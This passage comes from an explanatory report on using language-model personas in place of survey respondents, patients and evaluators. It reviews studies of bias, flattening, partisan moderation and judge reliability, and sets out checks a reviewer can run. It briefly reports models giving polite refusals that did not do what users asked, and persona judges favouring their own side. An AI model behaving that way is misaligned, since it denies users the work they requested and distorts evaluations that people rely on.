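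Flattening can produce part of this exaggeration. Suppose the variation is 1 unit between groups and 9 within them, so that group differences explain 10% of the total. If a model keeps the difference between groups but cuts the variation within them to 1 unit, that share rises to 50%. But Chen and colleagues also measured the gaps between groups directly and found them two to four times too large.

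A model can shrink some gaps between groups and widen others if it tends to give each group's most common answer. The made-up percentages below show how many people in each group agree with a statement.

| Group A | Group B | Real gap | Gap if everyone gives their group's most common answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 45% | 10 points | 100 points |
| 80% | 60% | 20 points | 0 points |

Suchecki and Florès provide evidence for a similar mechanism. They built 14,000 personas from real respondents to the European Social Survey, had Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5-mini answer 15 questions as these personas, and compared the results with the real people's answers. The models' answers correlated at 0.59 and 0.55 with the typical answer for someone with that profile. The real people's answers correlated with it at only 0.44, because people differ from what their profiles suggest. The models' answers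 correlated at 0.28 and 0.26 with those of the person they were imitating.

The models seemed to rely on a few details in the persona, especially the one closest in meaning to the question. When Suchecki and Florès removed the most influential detail, the next most influential one took its place on 13 of the 15 questions. An analyst can therefore write the answer into the persona by accident. If the retired teacher's description includes "distrusts computers", the persona will probably welcome paper records during the shutdown, and the hospital will learn nothing about real retired teachers from that answer.

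Wang, Shan and Ku (2026), in *Necessary for What?*, also found that models make groups look too alike, even when given a person's demographic details and eight of that person's earlier answers. The models preserved differences in circumstances, such as savings and debts, but flattened or reversed differences in attitudes to government and inequality. The errors were worst for religion and ethnic origin. When the researchers paired one person's earlier answers with another person's demographic profile, differences between groups mostly followed the profile. A panel may therefore reproduce a well-known difference between groups because of the demographic label, and not because it models the people well.

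These studies used different questions and methods, so their results can all be right. Chen and colleagues gave the models only demographic details, while Wang, Shan and Ku also supplied earlier answers and used the models' probabilities for every possible response. In *When LLMs Speak for Groups*, Ratto (2026) tested three leading models on ten surveys from the United States and Canada and found both kinds of error. Which error occurred depended on the topic, and different models sometimes distorted the same group in different ways on the same question. Overall, using the survey's average answer for every group would have been more accurate than using the models' answers.

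Ratto found that models can erase real differences in how easily groups get access to services. A hospital using simulated patients to plan for a shutdown would most need to know about those differences. The hospital also can't correct the answers for a consistent bias, because it can't tell in advance whether a given difference will be too large or too small.

A model can also make the reverse error and find differences where there are none. *Plausible but Not Valid* (2026) reports that models' answers changed with every demographic detail they received, including details that made no difference to real people's answers. A hospital relying on such a model, which lacks invariance, could print separate leaflets for two groups that would have been happy with the same one.

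### Who gets the worst imitation

The errors are larger for some groups than for others. Ratto found that models were less accurate for people with less education, lower incomes or no work, and for racial and ethnic minorities. When the Pew Research Center tested simulated versions of its own survey panel, errors were especially large for Republicans and Black adults (Smith 2026, *Can AI Stand In for Human Survey-Takers?*). Verasight's *Synthetic Sampling Report IV* describes an earlier test in which overall results on common political questions were off by no more than four percentage points, but errors for subgroups averaged 10 points and reached 30 for the smallest. Verasight sells surveys of real people, so it has an interest in this conclusion, but the pattern matches the other studies.

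The gap can be even wider outside rich countries. *Misalignment of LLM-Generated Personas with Human Perceptions in Low-Resource Settings* (2025) compared seven models with people in Bangladesh. The best model averaged 61.7% on questions about the local culture. One model scored 25% when playing a supporter of the Bangladesh Nationalist Party and 26.7% when playing a Buddhist, while no human group scored below 75%.

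An average can hide these distortions. Suppose a panel of simulated patients represents 90% of the hospital's patients accurately and is completely wrong about the other 10%, most of whom are poor or speak little English. The panel would look accurate overall, but it would be wrong about the patients a shutdown could harm most, since they may find it hardest to get help elsewhere.

### Simulated patients who understand everything

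A hospital might also ask simulated patients whether its instructions are clear. Yesil (2026), in *AI Personas Fail to Predict Real Patient Confusion*, summarises a study from the *Journal of Medical Internet Research* that tested this approach. The study compared 99 people with four models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6, which played people with various demographic profiles. Both groups read discharge summaries of the kind hospitals give patients and answered ten questions about each.

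The models matched people better on the facts in a summary than on how the summary came across. All four matched well-educated readers but had trouble matching less educated ones, even on basic comprehension. They also chose "I don't know" far less often than real people did. The gap was widest for summaries that were short but medically complex.

The base model can interpret the medical terms whichever persona it is assigned, and apparently has difficulty answering as if it couldn't. Gupta and colleagues found nearly the opposite problem in ChatGPT-3.5, whose answers underestimated what some people know. Neither model's answers reliably reflected what a particular person knows.

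In a safety check, it is more dangerous for simulated patients to understand too much than too little. If they approve a note that says "withhold anticoagulants peri-procedurally", a real patient may not understand it and may keep taking blood thinners before an operation. Simulated patients can still catch some mistakes, such as a missing phone number, but their approval isn't evidence that real patients will understand.

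### Whether interviews and personal data help

People who build simulated respondents might reasonably reply that a persona made from three or four demographic details is bound to be a stereotype, so the remedy is to give the model much more information about a real person. This more detailed kind of persona is often called a digital twin.

The best-known result comes from a study that interviewed more than 1,000 people for two hours each and gave the transcripts to a model. Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, report that its twins had a relative accuracy of 85% on the General Social Survey. Relative accuracy allows for the fact that people don't always repeat their own answers:

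*relative accuracy = accuracy of the twin ÷ accuracy of the person's own answers on a second try*

If people match their earlier answers 80% of the time and their twins match them 68% of the time, the relative accuracy is 85%. Peng and colleagues object that outsiders can't check how much of the survey the interviews had already covered, because the interviews aren't public.

Their own test used a public dataset of people's answers to more than 500 questions about their personality, knowledge and preferences. GPT-4.1 received all of a person's answers and then responded to new questions as that person's "twin". The new questions covered 164 outcomes in 19 studies, and the same people answered them too. Accuracy is 1 when the twin's answer matches the person's exactly, and it falls in proportion to the distance between their answers on the scale.

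| What the model knew about the person | Accuracy | Correlation with the person's answers |
|---|---|---|
| Over 500 answers | 0.748 | 0.197 |
| 14 demographic details | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| Nothing | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| No model, random answers | 0.629 | 0.001 |

The extra data barely changed accuracy but improved the correlation. Suppose two people rate their sense of control at 2 and 4 out of 7. If demographic personas answer 3 for both, each is one point off. If the twins answer 3 and 5, each is still one point off, but they now rank the two people correctly. Personal data can therefore help rank people without making the predicted ratings more accurate. Still, a correlation of 0.197 is weak. Newer base models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, did no better than the best version of GPT-4.1, at 0.232.

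Random answers also did surprisingly well, which makes relative accuracy easy to misread. An earlier study of the same people reported 72% accuracy and 88% relative accuracy, so the people themselves must have scored about 82% when they answered a second time. If random answers had scored 63% on those questions, as they did in the later test, their relative accuracy would have been 77%.

The twins' answers were also biased in particular directions. They correctly answered factual questions that their human counterparts got wrong, and expressed more trust in people and more acceptance of algorithms in hiring. Their answers varied less than people's on 154 of the 164 outcomes. A panel of twins might therefore underestimate how many patients would fall for a fake message from the hospital during an attack, or how many would object to an AI system on the phone line. Averaging more twins wouldn't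 fix this, because their errors don't cancel out.

Interviews look more useful in HugAgent, a test that researchers at MIT and elsewhere built from interviews with 54 people. According to Huxiu's *麻省理工等提出HugAgent* (2026), an interview raised GPT-4o's accuracy at predicting a person's answers about new situations from 40% to 63%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did best, at 69%, while people who answered again two weeks later matched their own earlier answers 86% of the time. The proponents are right that interviews can help, but longer ones didn't reliably help more, and one Qwen model's accuracy fell from 62% to 59% as it received more of the interview.

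Models had particular trouble predicting whether someone would change their mind. On healthcare questions, GPT-4o was right about this only 49% of the time, although when a person did change, it usually predicted the direction correctly. A shutdown is new to nearly every patient, so the hospital would be relying on twins for the kind of prediction they are worst at.

Detailed personal data also makes people easy to identify. In one of Wang, Shan and Ku's samples, four demographic details singled out 0.1% of respondents, eight survey answers singled out 18%, and all twelve together singled out 90%. A hospital would need a good reason to put that much patient information into a prompt.

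Peng and colleagues calculate that their digital twins estimated a group's average answer about as accurately as a random sample of ten people would, and a hospital can find ten patients to ask in a morning.

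## Are persona-based evaluators more neutral than people?

People are biased too, so a persona that gives distorted answers could still be more neutral than a human evaluator. The evidence favours personas most clearly on invariance, though it is mixed even there. It gives no reason to expect their errors to balance, and a persona with a political side can behave as if it had a stake in the result.

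### Impartiality

A stake in the result, like the product manager's bonus, does harm mainly through motivated reasoning, in which people judge evidence by whether it supports the conclusion they want. In *Replicating Human Motivated Reasoning Studies with LLMs*, Pate, He and colleagues (2026) tested whether models without personas do the same. They gave ten models the materials from four experiments on American political opinion with 8,558 participants. In one, people read about a 2007 energy law, and those who expected to have to justify their party loyalty moved towards their party's position. The models' opinions didn't follow the human pattern, as no model's average opinions correlated strongly with people's across the conditions of any experiment.

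This is modest evidence for impartiality, because cues that make people loyal to a party did not have the same effect on models that had no party. But how the information was presented affected whether the models gave an opinion at all, and Claude 4.5 Haiku left so many questions unanswered that Pate and colleagues had to drop it from all four comparisons. An evaluator that abstains more often under some framings than others can skew a result even if its answers favor neither side.

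A persona prompt can also give a model the loyalty it otherwise lacks. Pate and colleagues cite 2025 studies by Dash and colleagues and by Cho and colleagues in which personas biased models in ways that resemble motivated reasoning. *Mind the (Belief) Gap* (Borah, Houalla and Mihalcea, 2025) compared models with people more directly by repeating a 1966 experiment. In that experiment, each participant talked to four strangers, two who shared the participant's views and two who didn't, and then chose two of them to have coffee with or to work with in future. People chose the two who agreed with them, one of six possible pairs, 20% to 40% of the time in the coffee version and about 60% of the time in the work version. The three models averaged between 66% and 93% over both versions.

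Borah and colleagues then gave models political preferences and a task unrelated to politics, recognising an arbitrary pattern in sentences. The model could consult a source that shared its politics but was right only half the time, or one that disagreed with it politically but was right 80% of the time. The table shows how often it chose the less accurate source, and the effect of two debiasing prompts. One prompt reminded the model to be accurate, and the other described it as a "global political citizen" who respects other affiliations.

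| Model | No debiasing | Accuracy reminder | Global political citizen |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 72% | 67% | 68% |
| Llama-3 70B | 89% | 88% | 91% |
| Qwen-2.5 72B | 83% | 65% | 95% |

The reminder helped one model a lot and the others a little, while the citizen prompt made two of the models worse. Both prompts did better on another task, in which four personas from the same party discussed whether a news item was true. After the discussion, Republican personas on Llama-3 were right 38% of the time without debiasing and 55% with the citizen prompt, which is still poor because guessing would have scored about 50%. These models are old, and newer ones may handle both tasks better.

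Partisan personas also favor their own side when they moderate content. In *Ideology-Based LLMs for Content Moderation*, Civelli, Bernardelle and colleagues (2025) had six open models answer a political questionnaire as 200,000 different personas. For each model, they selected 400 personas with extreme positions and had them decide whether posts and memes were hateful. On Llama-3.1-70B, left-wing personas flagged 70% of hateful posts about liberals, compared with 51% for right-wing personas. For hateful posts about Republicans, left-wing personas flagged 56% and right-wing personas 68%. Qwen2.5-32B showed the same pattern. On the much smaller Llama-3.1-8B, left-wing personas flagged more posts about every group. The larger models may be more partisan because they are better at adopting their assigned personas.

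A hospital or a chatbot company would seldom assign its evaluators a political party. But these results suggest that a capable model given the persona of a patient advocate or a defence lawyer will also take that persona's side.

### Balanced error

Civelli and colleagues' results also show why accuracy is a poor guide to neutrality. Personas barely changed the text models' accuracy. Qwen2.5-32B, for example, classified 80.8% of 10,000 statements correctly without a persona and 81.3% with one. But an evaluator that wrongly flags 2,000 harmless statements has the same accuracy as one that misses 2,000 hateful ones.

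The direction of the errors can be worked out from figures that Civelli and colleagues publish. Precision is the share of flagged items that are hateful, and recall is the share of hateful items that the model flags, so

*share of items that are hateful = share flagged × precision ÷ recall*

With Llama-3.1-70B, personas on the authoritarian right flagged 31.5% of the statements, with a precision of 51.1% and a recall of 73.8%. These figures imply that about 22% of the statements were hateful according to the human labels. The table repeats the calculation for the other models. The last column gives the range across four groups of personas, from the authoritarian right to the libertarian left.

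| Model | Material | Hateful, by human labels | Flagged by personas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | Text | 22% | 29–31% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | Text | 22% | 28–33% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | Text | 22% | 32–37% |
| Idefics3-8B | Memes | 45% | 10–13% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | Memes | 45% | 3–6% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | Memes | 45% | 45–53% |

All four groups of personas flagged too much text on all three models. The two smaller models missed most of the hateful memes, whatever the persona's politics. The base model therefore influenced the direction of the errors far more than the persona did, and averaging left-wing and right-wing personas would have removed almost none of the tendency to over-flag text or under-flag memes.

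Some personas push a model's errors in one direction, especially those described as lenient or strict. *SLMJury* (2026) tested small models that judged whether answers were correct. A lenient persona cut the accuracy of Llama-3.1-8B by 10.2 percentage points, apparently because the model began to accept wrong answers that looked like reasonable attempts. A strict persona cut the accuracy of Phi-4-mini from 87.6% to 75.7% when the model could reason at length, because its reasoning led it to reject correct answers. Two stronger judges, Qwen3-14B and Phi-4, hardly changed.

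None of this shows that people's errors balance better. Civelli and colleagues used human labels as the correct answers, so their study can't detect a bias that the human labellers shared. A fair comparison of people and personas would require a question whose answer doesn't depend on the judgment of either, such as how often a chatbot gave dangerous advice.

### Invariance

The largest direct comparison of persona and human raters, a study of hate speech, gives the best evidence that personas are less affected by irrelevant details. *Human and LLM Biases in Hate Speech Annotations* (Giorgi, Cima and colleagues, 2025) started with about 136,000 labels that 8,472 people had given to social media posts. The data included each rater's age, race, religion and other characteristics, and the group each post attacked. The open model Solar then labelled the same posts, each time using a persona with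 the characteristics of the person who had labelled that post.

Giorgi and colleagues tested whether each group of raters judged posts about each target group differently from all other raters. For example, they compared Christians' labels on posts about bisexual people with other raters' labels on the same posts. The difference was statistically significant for 900 of the 1,950 combinations of rater and target group (46%) among human raters, but for only 65 (3.3%) among personas.

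They also measured which way each difference ran:

*intensity = (times the group saw more hate − times it saw less) ÷ (all times the two sides differed)*

An intensity of +1 means that the group saw more hate than the other raters whenever they disagreed, and −1 means that it always saw less. In the 36 combinations where both the people and the personas showed a significant difference, the correlation between their intensities was −0.105, which is close to none. Three other open models gave similar results. The correlation for how often the group and the other raters disagreed was higher, at 0.491, so the personas partly reproduced where raters disagree but not who sees more hate.

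A platform that replaced its human raters with these personas would therefore lose most of the differences between kinds of rater, but the remaining biases would often be new. For example, Christian personas strongly underrated hate against bisexual people compared with other personas. Anyone who tried to correct for the human raters' biases would often make the wrong correction.

The small number of differences between personas doesn't show that they are fair. Solar often gave the same answers with a persona as without one, so the personas agreed partly because the persona prompt changed so little. If Solar underrates some kind of hate, all its personas will too, and the comparison won't detect this because it has no correct answers to check against. Some of the differences between people may also reflect knowledge, since members of a group can recognise an insult that outsiders miss.

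Human raters showed only a mild tendency to protect their own group. Giorgi and colleagues found 16 significant differences between how raters and outsiders judged posts that attacked the raters' own group. The raters saw more hate than outsiders did in ten cases and less in six. Civelli and colleagues' partisan personas defended their own side more consistently, but the researchers had deliberately chosen extreme personas, and politics may divide people more than age or religion does.

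Invariance means that a judgment doesn't depend on who is judging or on irrelevant details about whoever or whatever is being judged. There is some evidence that model judges without personas can ignore such details. *Poli-Bias* (2026) used Claude Opus 4.5 and GLM-4.7 to score other models' answers about international conflicts, and hiding the countries' names had only a minor effect on the scores.

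Other tests are less encouraging. Staab, Dekoninck and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Generation of Bias-Eliciting Questions for LLMs*, asked leading models pairs of questions that differed only in the user's sex, race or religion. In one pair, a co-founder asked for an email proposing how to divide a company's shares among three founders. Grok 4 proposed giving a male user 40% and final authority over decisions, but a female user an equal 33%. All the models they examined showed some bias, GPT-5 the least. Staab and colleagues searched for questions that would provoke bias, so their results don't show how common it is in ordinary use. They scored the answers with GPT-5-mini, a smaller version of the model that did best, though its scores correlated well with those of 47 human participants.

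*Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (2026) examined 12 kinds of bias in judge models, including a preference based on answer length, and found that even strong judges such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet remained highly susceptible to several of them. A persona panel that compares risk memos could therefore favour a memo for its length. People may do the same, but the paper didn't test them.

### Even coverage

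Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) tests how evenly models argue either side of American political topics when told to. It used 1,350 pairs of requests, such as for one essay defending Democratic healthcare policy and another defending the Republican alternative. Claude Sonnet 4.5 graded whether the two answers in each pair matched in depth, engagement and strength of evidence.

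Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97%, Grok 4 96%, Claude Opus 4.1 95%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 94%, GPT-5 89% and Llama 4 66%. Anthropic has an interest in the result, but its grader scored two competitors' models slightly higher than its own. The conditions also differed, since GPT-5 and Gemini ran without the system prompts that the other models had.

This is the strongest support for the neutrality case, although the test had no human writers to compare the models with. American party politics is also a favourable subject because people have written a great deal in support of each side. Much less has been published on whether a hospital should divide its network or buy faster backups, and a model may argue for one option much better than the other.

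The model graders in Anthropic's test agreed with each other more often than people did. Sonnet 4.5 agreed with GPT-5 on 92% of the pairs and with Opus 4.1 on 94%, while human graders in a similar exercise agreed 85% of the time. But models can agree because they share mistakes, as the judges in earlier sections did. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* describes a disagreement over what even-handed means. GPT-5 sometimes accepted a pair as even-handed when one answer sounded helpful and neutral but didn't do what the user had asked. This affected Llama 4's scores the most. A test of even coverage should catch a polite refusal to argue one side.

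To cover each side evenly, an evaluator also has to know what each side thinks. Dong, Hu and Collier (2024), in *Can LLM be a Personalized Judge?*, gave models a description of a real person and two answers to a question, and asked which answer that person would prefer. On American survey questions, GPT-4 was right 187 times out of 300 (62.3%). Groups of three strangers who read the same descriptions and decided by majority were right 190 times (63.3%). Random guessing would have been right about 150 times.

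The model was therefore as accurate as the strangers, but neither was accurate enough to answer for someone absent. GPT-4 averaged higher, 72.5%, over four sets of questions, but one set raised the average considerably because its correct answers often restated something in the description. Dong and colleagues blame the descriptions, which often reveal little about a person's answer, as do the characteristics that Hu and Collier studied.

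The models also rated their own certainty out of 100. GPT-4 rated its certainty at 80 or more on only 16% of the full set of survey questions. It was right on 80% of those and 60% of the rest. GPT-3.5's ratings on the same questions didn't help show which of its answers were right. A panel that kept only confident answers would also tend to keep the people whose views are easiest to guess from a description, which could make it represent people less evenly.

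### The model without a persona

Removing an evaluator's persona doesn't guarantee that it is neutral. In the master's thesis *Persuasiveness and Bias in LLM*, Saumya Roy treated models without personas as neutral judges of whether other models' answers were biased. Roy chose the models that had been hardest to persuade in an earlier experiment. Resistance to persuasion protects a judge from clever rhetoric, but the judge may still have been biased from the start.

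Civelli and colleagues likewise describe their test without personas as a neutral setting. That is reasonable if "neutral" means only that the prompt adds no persona, because comparing the model's answers with and without a persona shows how much the persona changed them. The answers without a persona can still be biased.

Default models have political leanings. Giorgi and colleagues summarise a 2023 study by Santurkar and colleagues, which found substantial mismatches between models' opinions and those of many American groups. The mismatches persisted even when the models were told to answer as a particular group. Several studies from that period also found that models leaned left on issues such as immigration and gun rights. But Civelli and colleagues cite later work in which small differences in wording changed a model's apparent politics, so a single score from a political questionnaire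 means little.

In *Revealing Political Bias in LLMs through Structured Multi-Agent Debate*, Bandaru, Bindley and colleagues (2025) had a Republican, a Democrat and a neutral persona debate abortion, climate change, gun violence and illegal immigration. The short prompt for the neutral persona was just "You are Sam, an American." Another model scored each persona's position from 1 to 7 in every round, and Sam's positions were consistently closer to the Democrat's. On a factual question, siding with one party may simply be correct, but that explanation is less convincing for abortion, where much of the disagreement is about values. The scoring model was also small and may have had leanings of its own.

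OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) measures how much a question's wording biases a default model's answers. It covers 100 topics, with each question written five ways, from emotionally charged liberal to emotionally charged conservative. A grader penalised answers for faults such as giving one side more coverage, presenting political opinions as the model's own, or amplifying the user's language. Models stayed close to objective on neutral and mildly slanted questions and showed moderate bias on charged ones. Charged liberal questions had the largest effect. GPT-5 models scored about 30% lower for bias than earlier ones.

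OpenAI also estimates that fewer than 0.01% of ChatGPT's answers show any political bias. It partly attributes this low rate to how seldom users ask politically slanted questions, so the estimate is less reassuring for people who do ask them. OpenAI also used one of its own models, GPT-5 thinking, to grade the answers. The effect of charged wording is more relevant to an analyst, because it can shift an answer even without a persona.

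### Looking neutral

How neutral an evaluator looks can differ from how neutral it is. An article from Stanford Graduate School of Business describes research by Andrew Hall, a political economist there, and two co-authors, which found that users overwhelmingly thought some of the most popular models leaned left. A small change to the prompt made many models take a more neutral stance, and more users trusted the results. Hall suggests that companies could measure and adjust how their models come across.

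Perceptions of a model's bias can also change when the model stays the same. In *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (2026), some participants read a short warning that the model was biased against their party. The model was then 28% less persuasive to them than to participants who read a neutral message. If a warning can reduce a model's influence this much, a reputation for neutrality is valuable to anyone who wants to use the model to persuade people, whether or not the model is neutral.

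This is a problem for risk assessment because the usual signs of fairness are easy to produce. A persona panel can give the chatbot's managers a memo with equal space for each side, measured language and a caveat in every paragraph. The managers may trust it more than a blunt note from an emergency physician. But if the panel estimates the rate of dangerous advice at one in 50,000 conversations when the true rate is one in 5,000, the memo's balanced tone makes the error more persuasive.

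### Why a balanced cast can give a slanted result

Giving each side its own persona, such as one that favours releasing the chatbot and one that opposes it, doesn't guarantee that their biases will cancel out. This common response to bias works only under certain conditions, which a balanced list of personas may not meet.

Suppose the true chance of a serious failure in the first year is *q*, and the plain model's estimate is off by *b*. The persona that opposes the release raises the estimate by *u*, and the one that favours it lowers the estimate by *v*. The average of the two personas' estimates is

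*average = q + b + (u − v)/2*

A balanced panel's average estimate equals the true chance only if the model's own bias and the personas' average shift cancel out. Normally, that would require an unbiased model and two personas that shift its estimate by equal amounts in opposite directions. Suppose the true chance is 10% and the plain model estimates 6%. If the opponent raises that to 7% and the supporter lowers it to 3%, the panel's average is 5%, which is further from the true chance than the plain model's estimate.

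Civelli and colleagues' moderation results show this happening with real models. Human labelers marked every post in the table below as hateful, so an ideal moderator would have flagged them all. The last column weights left-wing and right-wing personas equally.

| Model | Posts attacking | Left-wing personas | Right-wing personas | Balanced panel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | Left-wingers | 60.5% | 42.0% | 51.3% |
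| Llama-3.1-8B | Right-wingers | 56.6% | 42.5% | 49.6% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | Left-wingers | 61.2% | 41.4% | 51.3% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | Right-wingers | 63.1% | 75.9% | 69.5% |

The smaller model's balanced panel flagged attacks on left-wingers and right-wingers at about the same rate. The larger model's panel flagged far more of the attacks on right-wingers than on left-wingers, because its right-wing personas defended their own side more strongly than its left-wing personas did. This pair of targets had the widest gap. Averaged over all seven political targets, the smaller model's balanced panel flagged 53% of attacks on the left and 48% of attacks on the right, while the larger model's flagged 58% and 63%. A gap alone doesn't prove a slant, since some attacks may be more blatant than others. But both models judged the same posts, so differences in blatancy alone don't explain why their gaps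 ran in opposite directions.

A model may also play one side less faithfully. Before the debates, Bandaru and colleagues interviewed the personas to check that their answers matched their assigned politics. Longer descriptions improved the match most for Republican personas, which suggests that the models were worse at predicting what a Republican would say when given short ones. During the debates, the Republican drifted towards the others, while the Democrat and the neutral persona mostly kept their positions. Someone who read only the closing statements might conclude that the Democrat had won the argument, but the model may just have been unable to keep playing a Republican.

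Speaking order also affected the personas' positions. In the early rounds, all three leaned further right when the Republican spoke first and further left when the Democrat did. The effect was significant for three of the four topics. It had mostly disappeared by the closing statements, but it would remain in a panel that stopped after one round.

Even if a model could play every persona equally well, someone would still have to decide what counts as balance. A panel with one supporter and one opponent of the chatbot's release represents both views equally, even if nine in ten emergency physicians would oppose the release. A panel that matched the physicians' views would have nine opponents for every supporter. The analyst also chooses which disagreement to balance. A panel split evenly over the release could consist entirely of personas who live near a hospital, and then none of them would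 raise the risk to a family two hours from the nearest clinic.

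## Checking a persona exercise before relying on it

Suppose the company behind the medical chatbot shows a reviewer its safety assessment. Six simulated clinicians read 450 scenarios, each containing a patient's message and the chatbot's answer. For each one, they estimated the chance that following the advice would harm the patient and rated the answer's danger from 0 to 10. The reviewer can run four checks. The first three need only the prompts and access to the base model, while the fourth needs people.

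The results apply only to this exercise. Rothschild, Marlar and colleagues (2026), in *Responsible AI Integration in Survey Research*, a report for the American Association for Public Opinion Research (AAPOR), warn against assuming that a model that does well at one task will do well at another, or that it will keep doing well. *Validating LLM-Generated Synthetic Survey Samples* (2026) likewise argues that researchers must test the particular procedure and use, because a model's general ability is not enough. If the company changes the base model, the reviewer should repeat the checks from the beginning.

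### Compare with no persona and with repeated runs

Disagreement among the six clinician personas may come only from random sampling. To check, the reviewer runs each persona nine times on the same scenario. If a single persona's estimates vary between runs with a standard deviation of 3 percentage points, averages of nine runs would have a standard deviation of 3 ÷ √9, or 1 point, even if all six persona prompts were identical.

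If the six personas' averages have a standard deviation of 1.1 points, there is no sign that the personas differ. By chance alone, the standard deviation would exceed about 1.55 points only one time in 20, so a standard deviation of 4 points would be strong evidence of a real difference. The reviewer should repeat this on a dozen scenarios in case the first was unusual.

The reviewer should also ask the plain model 54 times, to match the number of answers from the six personas. Some of these prompts should be reworded to allow for the effect of wording. If the plain model's average matches the panel's, the personas haven't changed the average estimate. They may still have contributed ideas, so the reviewer should list the hazards mentioned in each set of 54 answers. A panel fails this check if it has the same average as the plain model, no extra spread, and no hazards that the plain model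 missed.

Passing doesn't make a panel accurate, since personas that genuinely differ can still share the base model's errors.

### Swap an irrelevant detail

For a persona swap test, the reviewer takes 40 scenarios and has the physician persona assess each one twice, once as Emily Clarke and once as Chidi Okafor. Nothing else changes. Subtracting the first estimate from the second gives 40 shifts. Suppose they average 3 percentage points, with a standard deviation of 8:

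*standard error = 8 ÷ √40 = 1.26*

*ratio = 3 ÷ 1.26 = 2.4*

If the name had no average effect, a ratio this far from zero would occur only about 2% of the time, so the name probably matters. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.4 to 5.6 points, so the effect could be trivial or large enough to change a close decision.

The name can also affect individual estimates when the average shift is near zero, because it might raise some and lower others. To check for this, the reviewer can run the Emily Clarke persona twice on the same scenarios. Suppose the differences between those two runs have a standard deviation of 3 points, compared with 8 points when the name changes. The name then accounts for a standard deviation of √(8² − 3²), or about 7.4 points, and the persona fails the test regardless of the average shift.

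A reviewer can use the same method to test whether the order of the answer options matters. Chen and colleagues cite research by Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues in which the order and labels of the options affected models' survey answers. A reviewer who tests 20 harmless details should expect about one to look significant by chance, so any surprising result needs a second test on new scenarios.

Swap tests are especially important when a company uses simulated patients to check whether its chatbot treats different groups equally. *Plausible but Not Valid* warns that an audit without such tests could certify a system as unbiased based on simulated people whose own answers have demographic biases.

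The test can't detect the effect of a detail that nobody swapped. It also doesn't show which of two answers is right, and a persona that estimated a 10% chance of harm in every scenario would pass.

### Change the evidence

Lorenz and Fritz propose two conditions that any reliable estimator must meet. First, its estimates must be accurate on similar questions with known answers. Second, its estimates must respond to evidence, moving in the right direction when relevant information is added and back towards an uninformed guess when information is removed. Failing either condition is enough to reject an estimator, but one that meets both may still be wrong on other questions.

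Lorenz and Fritz call the second condition sensitivity, but Rothschild and colleagues use that word for how much results depend on the choice of prompt or model, where less is better. A good panel's estimates should change when the evidence changes, but not when only the wording does.

Suppose that in one scenario a parent reports that a three-year-old has a fever and a headache, and the chatbot recommends rest and fluids. The reviewer could make these changes, one at a time:

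| Change to the scenario | What the estimated chance of harm should do | What a failure looks like |
|---|---|---|
| Add a stiff neck and a rash that doesn't fade when pressed | Rise sharply | It rises by a point or two |
| Add that a doctor has just examined the child and ruled out meningitis | Fall | It rises, perhaps because the word "meningitis" now appears |
| Delete the symptoms | Move towards the average for all scenarios, with a wider range | The persona remains just as precise |
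| Add the child's favourite colour | Stay the same | It moves by more than it does between identical runs |

The reviewer should write down the expected result before running each version, because almost any result is easy to explain afterwards. The reviewer should also run each version several times to separate the effect of the change from sampling noise.

It is harder to say how far an estimate should move, but one solution is to supply a rate. The reviewer could tell the panel that 2 of 40 patients who followed similar advice came to harm, then change the 2 to 6 and then to 12. If the panel has no other evidence about the risk, its estimates should be near 5%, 15% and 30%. Estimates of 12%, 14% and 16% move in the right direction, but far too little.

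For the first condition, the company could use old cases in which doctors later established what was wrong with the patient. These cases should be unpublished or date from after the model's training, or the model may reproduce answers from its training data. Lorenz and Fritz checked for this by repeating one of their tests with only the results published after each model's training data ended. The average error rose slightly, from 4.5 to 5.3 percentage points for one model and from 4.9 to 6.7 for the other. These increases could be due to chance.

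Changing the evidence won't reveal that the evidence itself is wrong. If the company's scenarios leave out patients who describe their symptoms badly, a panel can respond correctly to every change and still make the chatbot look safer than it is.

### Compare with people

Before comparing personas with people, the reviewer has to decide whether the personas need to match each person's choice or only the share of people making each choice. Suppose that after reading the chatbot's answer, 70 of 100 patients would phone their doctor and 30 would go to hospital. If every simulated patient phones the doctor, the simulation matches 70 of the real patients but predicts no hospital visits. If 70% of the simulated patients phone and 30% go to hospital, assigned at random, they match only about 58 real patients (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.58) but predict the right number of visits, which is what a hospital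 needs to plan its staffing. *Prompt changes that raise individual-level agreement in language model survey simulations* (2026) finds that prompts can improve the match with individual choices while worsening the match with overall shares.

For ratings, the reviewer may want to know whether the panel can replace the people who would otherwise do the work. Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025) designed *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* to answer this question. An annotator is someone who labels or rates items. The test asks whether a model represents a group of annotators about as well as one of its own members does. For the chatbot, it would work like this:

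1. Draw 50 to 100 of the chatbot's answers at random. Have the panel and at least three physicians separately label each one safe, doubtful or dangerous.
2. Set one physician aside. For each answer, work out what share of the other physicians chose the panel's label, and what share chose the label of the physician you set aside.
3. Find the percentage of answers on which the panel matched the others at least as well as that physician did, and the percentage on which the physician matched them at least as well as the panel did. Ties count for both.
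4. Test whether the panel's percentage is significantly higher than the physician's percentage minus an allowance, *ε*. The allowance reflects how much cheaper the model is. Calderon and colleagues suggest 0.2 for experts, 0.15 for other skilled annotators and 0.1 for crowd workers.
5. Repeat this for each physician, with a statistical correction for running several tests.
6. If the panel wins against at least half of the physicians, the rule allows it to replace human annotators.

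With *n* answers, the statistic in step 4 is

*t = (physician's share − panel's share − ε) ÷ (s/√n)*

where *s* is the standard deviation of the item-by-item differences. A sufficiently negative *t* counts as a win for the panel. Here is a made-up example with 100 answers and an allowance of 0.2:

| Physician set aside | Panel at least as good | Physician at least as good | *t* | Does the panel win? |
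|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 75% | 70% | −3.4 | Yes |
| B | 65% | 80% | −0.7 | No |
| C | 72% | 73% | −2.6 | Yes |

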